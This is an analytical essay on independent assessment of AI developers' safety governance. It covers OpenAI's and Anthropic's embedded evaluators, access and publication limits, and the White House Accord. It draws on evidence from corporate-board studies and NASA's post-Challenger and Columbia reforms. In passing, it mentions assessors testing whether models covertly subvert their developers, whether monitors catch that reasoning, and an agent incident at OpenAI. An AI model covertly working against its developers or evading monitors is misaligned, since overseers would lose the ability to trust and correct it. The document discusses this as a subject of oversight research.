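Six people is also a small team for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He expected METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. Bank examiners also work for a government that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. But checking who approved a dozen releases takes far less reading than assessing the models, so six people could do it comfortably if they chose to.

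### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman matched Amodei's pledge in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the four agreements that followed.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit | Connection with who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; talks only to employees OpenAI has authorised | None directly |
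| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | Monitoring records may show how staff reacted to alarms |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Safety case documents; a later study may cover release decisions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | None |

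Each agreement covers how models behave or how well OpenAI tests them. thezvi objects that none of the four involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He is right about the scopes as signed. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It could find all four true at a company that does not inform its safety committee about its models.

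The nearest thing to a governance assessment is a second study that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027. It would last about eight weeks, with information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. The study could show whether a bad result ever delayed a launch and who considered that result. The two organizations have not settled the details.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, thezvi notes, wanted to analyse internal incidents, giving the attack on Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. An incident review usually has to establish who saw a warning and who allowed the work to continue, so leaving incidents out deprives outsiders of their best chance of learning why OpenAI's evaluations carried on in June and July. METR did look at the incident earlier, but two of its staff and a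 researcher from another nonprofit had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents' judgment was much worse than a human researcher's.

### What an assessor may repeat

The rule on conversations with employees would hinder an inquiry into who decides more than any other part of OpenAI's terms. Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

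The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken about what happened in another team. It may do little harm when the claim is about a model, because Apollo can run a test and establish the fact itself. Claims about authority are harder for Apollo to check. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had shortened the safety report before it went to the committee, Apollo probably couldn't find the two versions, because its access covers models, training data and monitoring systems, and so it would need OpenAI to confirm an accusation against the company. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that it had refused to confirm something, but not what the accusation was.

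OpenAI also authorises the people Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An employee with a complaint about management therefore cannot raise it with Apollo in confidence.

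The assessors cannot read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. This matters more for finding out who decides than for testing a model. Slack might be the best single source on who decides, because it is where an executive would write that a model will ship regardless of the review. For now, such messages would come out mainly through litigation.

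OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the authorised list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Assessors would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, because they would have to see the information to judge why OpenAI withheld it.

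The three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already made that pledge, and said nobody had a good answer. The researchers have an obvious grievance against the company, but the assessors' own description supports them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

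### A line to the safety committee

Under Transluce's terms, its complete, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the terms could change what the company's overseers know. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the committee. Transluce may also raise concerns with the committee directly.

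The committee will therefore receive a report on OpenAI's tests from people whom OpenAI's managers neither employ nor pay. Kolter already receives the commercial board's papers, but this report depends much less on what management chooses to tell directors. The committee will also learn about models that OpenAI uses only internally, on which Transluce may publish nothing. OpenAI's summer failures began in internal testing, so the committee most needs independent information about these models.

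It also creates a rare opportunity to observe the committee. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved or declined each request. If OpenAI declines an important request and Transluce appeals, the committee will have to decide between an outside assessor and management, and the public may see the result. A committee that simply approves management's decisions would probably let the refusal stand. One appeal wouldn't show whether the committee is independent, since the refusal might be justified, but it would leave a record of how the committee ruled on a decision management wanted upheld.

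### The White House Accord and the word "auditor"

The six signatories of the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Banks and listed companies organise financial controls in a similar way. The staff who run a process follow rules, a separate team tests whether they do, outsiders test the results again, and directors hear from all of them.

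The four layers are more useful than a committee alone if information can reach senior levels without passing through the managers it concerns. A company could have all four and still route every report through its chief executive. Whether information can bypass those managers depends on who appoints and can dismiss the head of the checking team, and on whether the outside auditor meets directors without executives present.

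OpenAI and Anthropic describe the outside reviews differently. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro, and counts its four November agreements towards this. An evaluator who tests whether a model deceives its users might satisfy Anthropic's version. An auditor would take the "controls" in OpenAI's version to include approvals and escalation as well as technical safeguards, but Goodfire's and Apollo's work hardly covers approvals or escalation. If the signatories can choose the easier reading, outside reviewers may never examine who decides.

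No court can enforce the Accord, and its signatories only aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor could then test whether the committee exists and whether its mandate is well designed, but would have to wait to test how it operates. A committee that meets quarterly meets only four times a year, and even four perfect meetings would be compatible with a process that fails up to 53% of the time. For the first year or two, an auditor's account of what happened at each meeting would be far more useful than an overall opinion.

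### What the law requires

Laws could define the auditor's job more precisely than a voluntary accord, but most so far have not covered the decision itself. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed their safety frameworks. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, so no outsider has to check routinely for breaches.

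Two other Californian proposals from 2025 concern who does the checking. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and its original version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This defence would give companies a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Registration helps exclude unqualified and dishonest auditors, but it doesn't determine what an auditor must examine.

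The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. They also agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks at each level of the organisation. An outside auditor could check whether real decisions match those assignments, but companies have considerable freedom under the code to do the checking themselves.

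*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) argues for more demanding outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information, and describes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside assessments that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support agreements between countries that do not trust each other. The proposal covers a company's practices as well as its models, while OpenAI's first agreements mostly do not cover practices. Fixed levels would also prevent a company from using the same name for six weeks of access to selected models and a year of full access.

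### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A common worry about auditors is that they won't report what they find because they depend on the company that hired them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

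A smokestack reading is much easier to recheck than a judgment about who influenced a release, so the effect might be weaker at an AI developer, or the bias might be harder to notice. But the experiment shows that honest reporting can depend on the terms of the job. Evaluators at AI developers have partly solved this problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, though it received free model usage. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. These benefits are small compared with an audit fee.

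A harder problem to fix is that Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers and can decline to invite a critic back. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who come on site, which it says is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An honest evaluator who wants access next year may still soften a sentence or study a question the company finds comfortable. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that METR has not done so there. But if a company had picked a timid evaluator, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the lack of criticism reflected timidity or a clean result.

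Some evaluators have ties to AI developers that go beyond a contract. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers improve the models it is assessing, and thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. These ties are not evidence of bias, and in a field this small any qualified evaluator will have some. Anthropic's test is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which usually keep people from moving directly between a company and its assessor.

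The two companies differ most on the right to publish. NDTV reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but it carries a different risk for a governance finding. If an assessor discovers that a committee never discussed a model, the company can hold the missing meeting during the delay and announce that the problem is solved. The published report should therefore describe what the assessor first found, with the date, as well as the fix.

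Since 2002, US law has required a committee of independent directors at each listed company to appoint the outside auditor, set its pay and receive its reports, so that executives don't choose the people who check their accounts. AI developers could do the same for safety assessments. OpenAI's committee could select the next assessors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could renew METR's mandate or choose its successor. The arrangement would be weaker at OpenAI because its two boards overlap, but an assessor hired by the committee could at least ask for the committee's minutes without first asking management. However, the assessor would be in the awkward position of examining some decisions made by the committee that hired it.

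## What statistical studies of corporate reform have found

An assessor with a safety committee's minutes would still need to know what ordinary minutes look like. Researchers have some idea from reading the minutes of other companies' boards. They have also followed hundreds of firms that added outside directors, promoted risk officers or announced plans to please shareholders. Their data end in 2010 or earlier and cover no AI developer, but still provide normal rates of dissent and evidence of which reforms went along with a change in conduct.

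### How often boards refuse the chief executive

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the complete minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what each person said at 402 board and committee meetings, covering a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by hand, noting whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information, changed the plan, or had more than one option to choose from.

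The boards rejected a proposal, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of decisions (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach 2013). The 2011 abstract gives 3.3%, but that is how often directors split among themselves. The rejection rate was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Directors were given a single option in 99% of cases. They were much more active before the vote, asking for more information on 8% of items and changing or starting something themselves on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive.

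These rates matter for judging a committee that has never refused a release. Refusals are so rare, at 2.5% of proposals, that a working committee would often approve 20 releases in a row, so a clean record is weak evidence of a rubber stamp. Questions are more telling. A board that asks for more information on 8% of items would get through 20 without asking only 19% of the time, so an observer who began with even odds should then be 84% confident that the board is a rubber stamp. The rate of requests varied from 1% to 21% between companies, though, and at the least inquisitive one a run of 20 items without a request would have been normal. (These figures treat items as independent and assume that a rubber stamp never asks anything.)

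Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee fits the Israeli pattern of few formal interventions and many more requests for data, but it can't show how good the requests were. Two of the Israeli boards approved similar plans for early retirement after directors asked about the cost, and a voting record would not distinguish the two approvals. At one company, the chief executive gave a single total without explaining his assumptions, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the chief executive gave detailed figures, the directors asked which employees would qualify, and they approved the plan only at the next meeting, after he had answered.

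Some of the minutes show plainly who had real authority. Two boards thought that the annual budget needed large cuts. One made its chief executive write a new budget. The other approved the original after its chief executive said he regarded the directors' intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. OpenAI's directors might find such a reply hard to resist, knowing that Sam Altman was reinstated days after the board dismissed him. At a third company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner by himself and told the board in an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

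The public record can also make a board look weaker than it was. Four of the eleven companies had replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and in at least two cases the board had forced out someone who appeared to leave by choice.

Eleven companies in one small country are a narrow sample. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out whatever directors and executives settled in private, which could include a chief executive dropping a plan after a phone call, so the true rate of influence is probably higher than 2.5%. But the chief executive attended virtually every meeting, which may have discouraged some directors from objecting.

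### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Minutes describe how a board behaves but not whether changing the board would change the company. Comparing a company before and after a reform is often misleading, because companies choose when to reform and tend to do it after something has gone wrong.

Suppose a developer averages four serious incidents a year, with the number varying by chance. If it sets up a safety committee after a year with eight, the next year will probably bring about four even if the committee does nothing, and the company can truthfully announce that incidents have halved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The count also depends on how hard the company looks for incidents. OpenAI may record more next year even if its agents behave better, because its new automated monitors alert staff to possible breaches.

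Comparing companies that reformed with companies that didn't can mislead because the two groups differed to begin with, a problem economists call selection. Careful companies may take fewer risks and also appoint more overseers, which makes the overseers look effective. Companies that take large risks may appoint more overseers because they need them, which makes the overseers look useless or even harmful.

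The cleanest solution is for someone other than the company to decide whether it reforms. Researchers did this in Gujarat by assigning pollution auditors at random, but no one has assigned boards of directors that way. Occasionally a law does something similar by forcing some companies to make a change that others had already made.

### Outside directors whom the law required

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, some US companies had to add outside directors. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010, *When are outside directors effective?*) used this requirement to estimate how outside directors affect company performance. Because the companies did not choose when to add the directors, the estimates largely avoid the selection problem.

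The effect of adding outsiders to a board depended on how hard it was to learn about the company. Company performance improved when information was easy to get and worsened when it was hard to get. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues reasoned that well-informed outsiders can keep managers in check, but poorly informed ones may push a company towards unprofitable plans.

This result is worse than theory would suggest. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer who knows nothing approves what the subordinate recommends, so adding uninformed directors should change very little. If performance fell, the new directors presumably either acted on poor information or replaced insiders who knew more.

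Information about an unreleased AI model is very hard to get. Only the developer's staff can test the model freely, and even they may not understand the results. A developer would therefore probably gain little from adding outside directors unless it also made it easier for them to get information. It helps to have members who can read a technical report themselves, as Kolter and Paul Christiano can. Transluce's findings, which OpenAI's committee receives unredacted, also help.

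Duchin and colleagues measured company performance, so their finding doesn't fully apply to AI developers, where a safety committee that delays a profitable model may be doing its job. The warning that uninformed directors make mistakes still applies, and at an AI developer they could hold up a harmless model as easily as they approve a dangerous one. The companies that the law forced to change had also had fewer outside directors until then, so adding another may have less effect, good or bad, at a developer whose board is already mostly outsiders.

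Directors also need time to learn. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* has an answer for US industrial firms.

In that 2004 paper, firms were less profitable when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. These firms were also no more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results than firms with insider-dominated boards.

Extra committee work within one company seems to have a different effect. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied companies where most independent directors served on at least two of the three main board committees. These companies paid less excess compensation, manipulated their earnings less and tied the chief executive's job more closely to results, but their directors gave weaker strategic advice.

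This suggests that extra duties do not always weaken oversight. A director who sits on two committees of the same company may hear about a problem twice. OpenAI could similarly argue that people who sit on both its boards may be better informed, though the overlap does not make them more independent. No law required these board arrangements, so selection could explain part of both results.

### Risk officers at American banks

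Large banks resemble AI developers in one useful respect, which is that they employ specialists to restrain colleagues whose rewards come from taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From company filings they built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. Four parts of the index concern the chief risk officer:

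- whether the bank had one;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

The other two parts are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

They were most interested in tail risk, which they defined as a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. They wanted to know whether banks were appointing risk managers "without giving them any real powers", to satisfy supervisors, while traders and executives stayed in control.

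Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of risk management strength in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. They warn against taking the sizes of these differences literally, because they come from comparing different banks in two extreme years.

Their more careful test covers 1995 to 2010 and compares each bank with itself in other years. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a bank, such as a cautious culture. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13% fall in tail risk the following year, which would bring a 4.7% loss down to about 4.1%. The test can't separate the effects of changes that happen together, for example when a bank responds to a scare by cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer in the same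 year. After further tests, they concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result.

Comparisons that didn't adjust for size and other differences between banks gave mixed results. Banks with an above-median index for the year had significantly lower tail risk than the others, but the correlation between a bank's index and its tail risk the following year was not statistically significant. Size may have obscured the link, because bigger banks tended to have stronger risk functions and the very largest had higher tail risk.

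The study gives weaker evidence of how the risk officers made a difference. Banks with strong risk functions seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but that link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the large holdings of the biggest banks. The index also records only status and structure, so it can't be used to tell which trades a risk officer stopped.

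In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 they all did, so having one no longer distinguished a careful bank from a reckless one. The officer's pay and seniority still did, as only 43.5% of the banks had the officer among their five best-paid executives in 2009. If the signatories of the White House Accord all set up board committees, having a committee would not distinguish them either, and it would be more useful to compare the committees' expertise, standing and number of meetings.

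Many banks lost heavily in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. Risk functions improved across the industry after 1999, perhaps partly because a new law had let banks into riskier business. An industry-wide wave of reform can therefore leave the worst performers as far behind as before. The finding also qualifies the assumption that trouble makes companies reform, since the banks in the most trouble improved no faster than the others.

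### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. The board approves a plan to buy a certain number, but the company doesn't have to buy any. Researchers can therefore compare what hundreds of companies announced with what they did, which is very hard to do with safety policies.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 544 share buyback plans that large US corporations adopted between 1986 and 1990. In an average year, a company bought back about 9% of the shares its plan allowed. Companies bought back less when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power by combining the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the proportion of directors who had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired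 the board, and how little stock the directors owned.

Companies carried out less of their plans when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not fully carried out theirs. This effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. OpenAI would get a mixed score on chief executive power. Bret Taylor, not Sam Altman, chairs its board, but most of its directors joined after Altman became chief executive.

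Companies that adopt buyback plans may differ from those that don't, so Westphal and Zajac first estimated what made a company likely to adopt one, using data that included companies without a plan. They then used that estimate to correct their comparison of adopters. The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Companies can also have good reasons not to finish a buyback, such as a shortage of cash, though Westphal and Zajac adjusted for cash flow and share returns.

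Westphal and Zajac's earlier work on executive pay is more troubling for anyone who relies on outside reactions. In 54% of the long-term incentive plans they examined, which were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to results, the company never granted any shares. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they used data from more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices rose when companies announced such plans, whether or not they carried them out. Companies that adopted a plan only for show were also less likely to make other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

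An earlier paper by Gaver, Gaver and Battistel found no significant market reaction to these plans, possibly because its sample included smaller companies. If the later result holds, praise from investors or officials is poor evidence that a reform has substance. The praise may even do harm if lawmakers, satisfied with a voluntary committee, drop a binding rule.

The University of Illinois described a study of more than 7,600 share buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, in which firms showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Some of them may have run out of money. But a company that needs good news also has a reason to announce a plan whether or not it intends to carry it out, and an AI developer is in that position just after an incident.

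Requiring companies to report what they do after announcing a plan may make them more likely to carry it out. From January 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made companies report their actual buybacks every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* (2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete their programmes. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in business conditions could account for some of the improvement. Still, the rule was inexpensive and required no judgment about anyone's motives. A rule that made developers publish how many releases their safety committee had reviewed, and how many it had delayed, would work the same way.

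### Applying these methods to a handful of companies

Each way round the selection problem needs something that AI developers mostly can't supply yet.

| Method | Study | What could still mislead | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law forces some companies to change | Duchin and colleagues | The companies it affected already differed from the rest | Needs a rule that binds some large developers and spares similar ones |
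| Each company compared with itself over many years | Ellul and Yerramilli | Something else changed in the same year | Needs a longer record than most safety committees have |
| A model of who adopts a plan, then of who carries it out | Westphal and Zajac | The model of adoption may be wrong | Needs hundreds of companies |
| Conduct before and after a disclosure rule | *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open* | Business conditions changed too | Possible, if a regulator can get figures from before the rule |

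The Accord makes comparison harder because six of the largest developers promised the same four layers on the same day. If incidents fall across all six in 2027, the new committees may have helped, or the developers may have trained better-behaved models. Researchers will have hardly any similar companies without committees to compare them with.

Researchers could learn more by studying individual decisions instead of companies. A large developer makes many small choices each year about which staff and systems may use a model internally. It could have the committee's analysts review a random half of these choices beforehand and the other half afterwards, then count how often the review changed the plan. This would measure the effect of review on routine decisions fairly well. It would provide much less evidence about a launch that the chief executive badly wants, because no responsible company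 would randomize whether its committee reviewed such a launch in time.

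## How safety reforms at Boeing and NASA were assessed

Researchers can't run statistical comparisons on a single organisation, but they can study from the inside whether a reform changed how people work. NASA and Boeing both set up new safety bodies after fatal accidents, and official investigators went in years later to see what those bodies did.

### The safety office that NASA set up after Challenger

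The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry, partly blamed a lack of independent safety oversight. It recommended a new office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, enough staff of its own, and a head who reported to the Administrator, the agency's chief.

NASA Administrator James Fletcher created the office in July 1986, so the recommendation would have looked complete on the agency's organisation chart. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of the office never got direct authority. Safety staff at the centres that ran the shuttle still depended for money on the programmes they were supposed to check. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress had made NASA set up separate safety offices, but the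 programmes paid for those too.

Outside reviewers noticed the weakness early. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the new structure might have "appeared adequate" but concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. It had looked at who funded the safety offices, but NASA did not centralise the funding in response. In 1999 another team, which NASA had set up after several close calls, found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. A 2002 task force added that no independent safety body had the power to halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested giving such a body one of three "keys" to every launch, so that nothing could fly without its consent.

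In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the Apollo fire, examined a new contract that moved much of the shuttle work, and many safety duties, to a single company. The panel concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. The contract's good marks "proved temporary", in the words of the Columbia investigators, because its effects took years to appear. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA came to rely on the contractor to find problems.

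### A safety office with a signature and no voice

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Investigators spent seven months studying the causes, using interviews, engineers' emails and recordings of meetings.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at the start of its investigation that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The board checked this by tracing how NASA had handled the question of whether foam had seriously damaged the orbiter. Engineers asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, and managers of the shuttle programme refused. Other engineers' emails raising concerns about the landing never reached the team managing the mission. Safety staff sat in all three groups that dealt with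 the foam but were "largely silent" in each.

The headquarters safety office had formal authority. It reviewed the preparations for each launch and signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. On paper, this power was at least as strong as that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose right to approve releases remains unclear. But the signature meant little because the office had no independent source of analysis. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the centres, so it funded the experts who checked it. According to the investigators, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's conclusions or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more. They were in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed overseer.

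One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles at once, serving the centre, the programme and headquarters, so three lines on NASA's organisation chart led to the same person. Before each launch, he ran a review that informed headquarters about safety, which required him to assess his own work independently. An AI developer could easily create a similar conflict if one executive prepares the safety evidence, briefs the board committee and sits on the advisory group.

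NASA's waivers gave the clearest numerical evidence of who made the decisions. A waiver allows a part to fly even though it doesn't meet a requirement. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards that could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without review. Each waiver was a decision to accept a deadly risk, and the programme responsible for cost and schedule controlled the waivers.

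The investigators also objected that engineers had to prove the foam had endangered the shuttle, without the pictures that might have shown it, when managers should have had to prove the shuttle was safe. A committee that can only halt a release carries the same burden of proof as those engineers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms reverses that burden.

Some of these failures probably look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, since foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. Nobody can know whether a stronger office would have insisted on the pictures, or whether NASA could then have saved the crew. But the investigators established that the safety organisation had no visible effect on a question clearly within its remit.

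### The demand for a technical authority

The investigators looked for organisations that handled similar dangers better. In the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programmes, people with no responsibility for cost or schedule control the technical requirements and decide on exceptions. The investigators also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the Air Force. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the Air Force may have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch, which could explain some of the difference.

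The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an abnormal event, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Explaining the recommendation, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as the journalist Warwick reported.

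This went further than the 1986 office because it moved an approval right outside the programme. The right to decide what counts as abnormal may matter as much as the right to grant waivers. Managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue, so the strikes no longer led to a safety decision that anyone could refuse. OpenAI has left a similar gap by not explaining what it counts as a safety issue.

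### Twelve of fifteen recommendations met

In June 2003 NASA's Administrator appointed two veteran astronauts to lead an outside group, the Return to Flight Task Group, which would check NASA's response to 15 of the investigators' 29 recommendations. The investigators wanted NASA to carry out these 15 before the next launch. One member compared the job to an umpire calling balls and strikes, according to the group's interim report. In its final report, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15.

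| What the investigators had asked for | Verdict, June 2005 |
|---|---|
| Stop the fuel tank from shedding debris | Not met; the tank could still shed pieces that might cripple an orbiter |
| Make the orbiter more resistant to debris | Not fully met; NASA dropped its long-term plan after the decision to retire the fleet by 2010 |
| Find ways to inspect and repair damage in orbit | Inspection met; repair not met, by a slim margin of opinion |
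| Inspect the heat-resistant panels on the wings and nose | Met |
| Get better pictures from the ground, of the tank and of the orbiter (three recommendations) | Met |
| Qualify the boosters' bolt catchers properly | Exceeded; NASA redesigned them |
| Have two people present when workers seal an area, use the standard definition of stray debris, and photograph finished work digitally (three recommendations) | Met |
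| Arrange to use another agency's satellite images | Met |
| Keep the flight schedule consistent with resources | Met |
| Train the mission management team for emergencies | Met |
| Write a detailed plan for reorganising | Met for the plan; "mixed" for the actual changes |

Only the recommendation in the last row concerns who holds decision rights, and NASA met it by writing a plan. The investigators had asked for just a plan before the next flight, because they didn't want a reorganisation to delay it. Preparations took longer than expected, so the group also looked at the changes NASA had made. The planned technical authority fitted the recommendation, but people inside the agency still resisted it, and the group thought it would take time to see whether the authority could overcome that resistance. NASA had refused outright to make the field centres' safety offices report directly to headquarters,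 and the group sympathised. Work on the third change, to the office meant to integrate all parts of the shuttle, was uneven.

A reader who saw only the count of 12 would therefore miss that NASA had rejected one of the three organisational changes. The count also leaves out NASA's culture, which the investigators had blamed for the accident. They made no specific recommendation about it, so the group did not treat it as something NASA had to fix before flying.

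### What seven members saw in the same meetings

Seven of the Return to Flight Task Group's 26 members wrote a separate critique, which took up about 20 of the final report's 216 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*. The seven agreed that the improvements were real, but they had also looked at how managers behaved while making them (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

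At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager remarked that "items don't have to be certified to fly" and that NASA could get a waiver for the safety certificate if necessary. Nobody objected, although more senior people were in the room. The same month, the fuel tank project announced that it would list its unfinished verification work in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it would not need waivers. If a programme can record its exceptions under another name, the technical authority keeps its exclusive right to grant waivers but receives fewer requests.

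The seven also described a paper on the risks that NASA had accepted before the flight. The paper named no authors and had no approval signatures, so readers could not tell who had accepted the risks. An overseer can, in practice, only advise if a programme can ignore it without consequence. When a manager at the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a new body for independent assessments, formally asked the programme to pause while his staff evaluated its computer models, the programme ignored him. The centre and others later reviewed the models to a limited extent.

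Richard Covey, who led the group with Thomas Stafford, replied that personal observations did not represent the whole group's views (*Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*). He agreed that NASA may have slowed itself down by rushing into every recommendation without setting priorities. The seven acknowledged that they were judging with hindsight, but said they had seen these habits many times. Their examples are stronger evidence than their general complaints about weak leadership, because NASA could have checked the date, the meeting and what was said.

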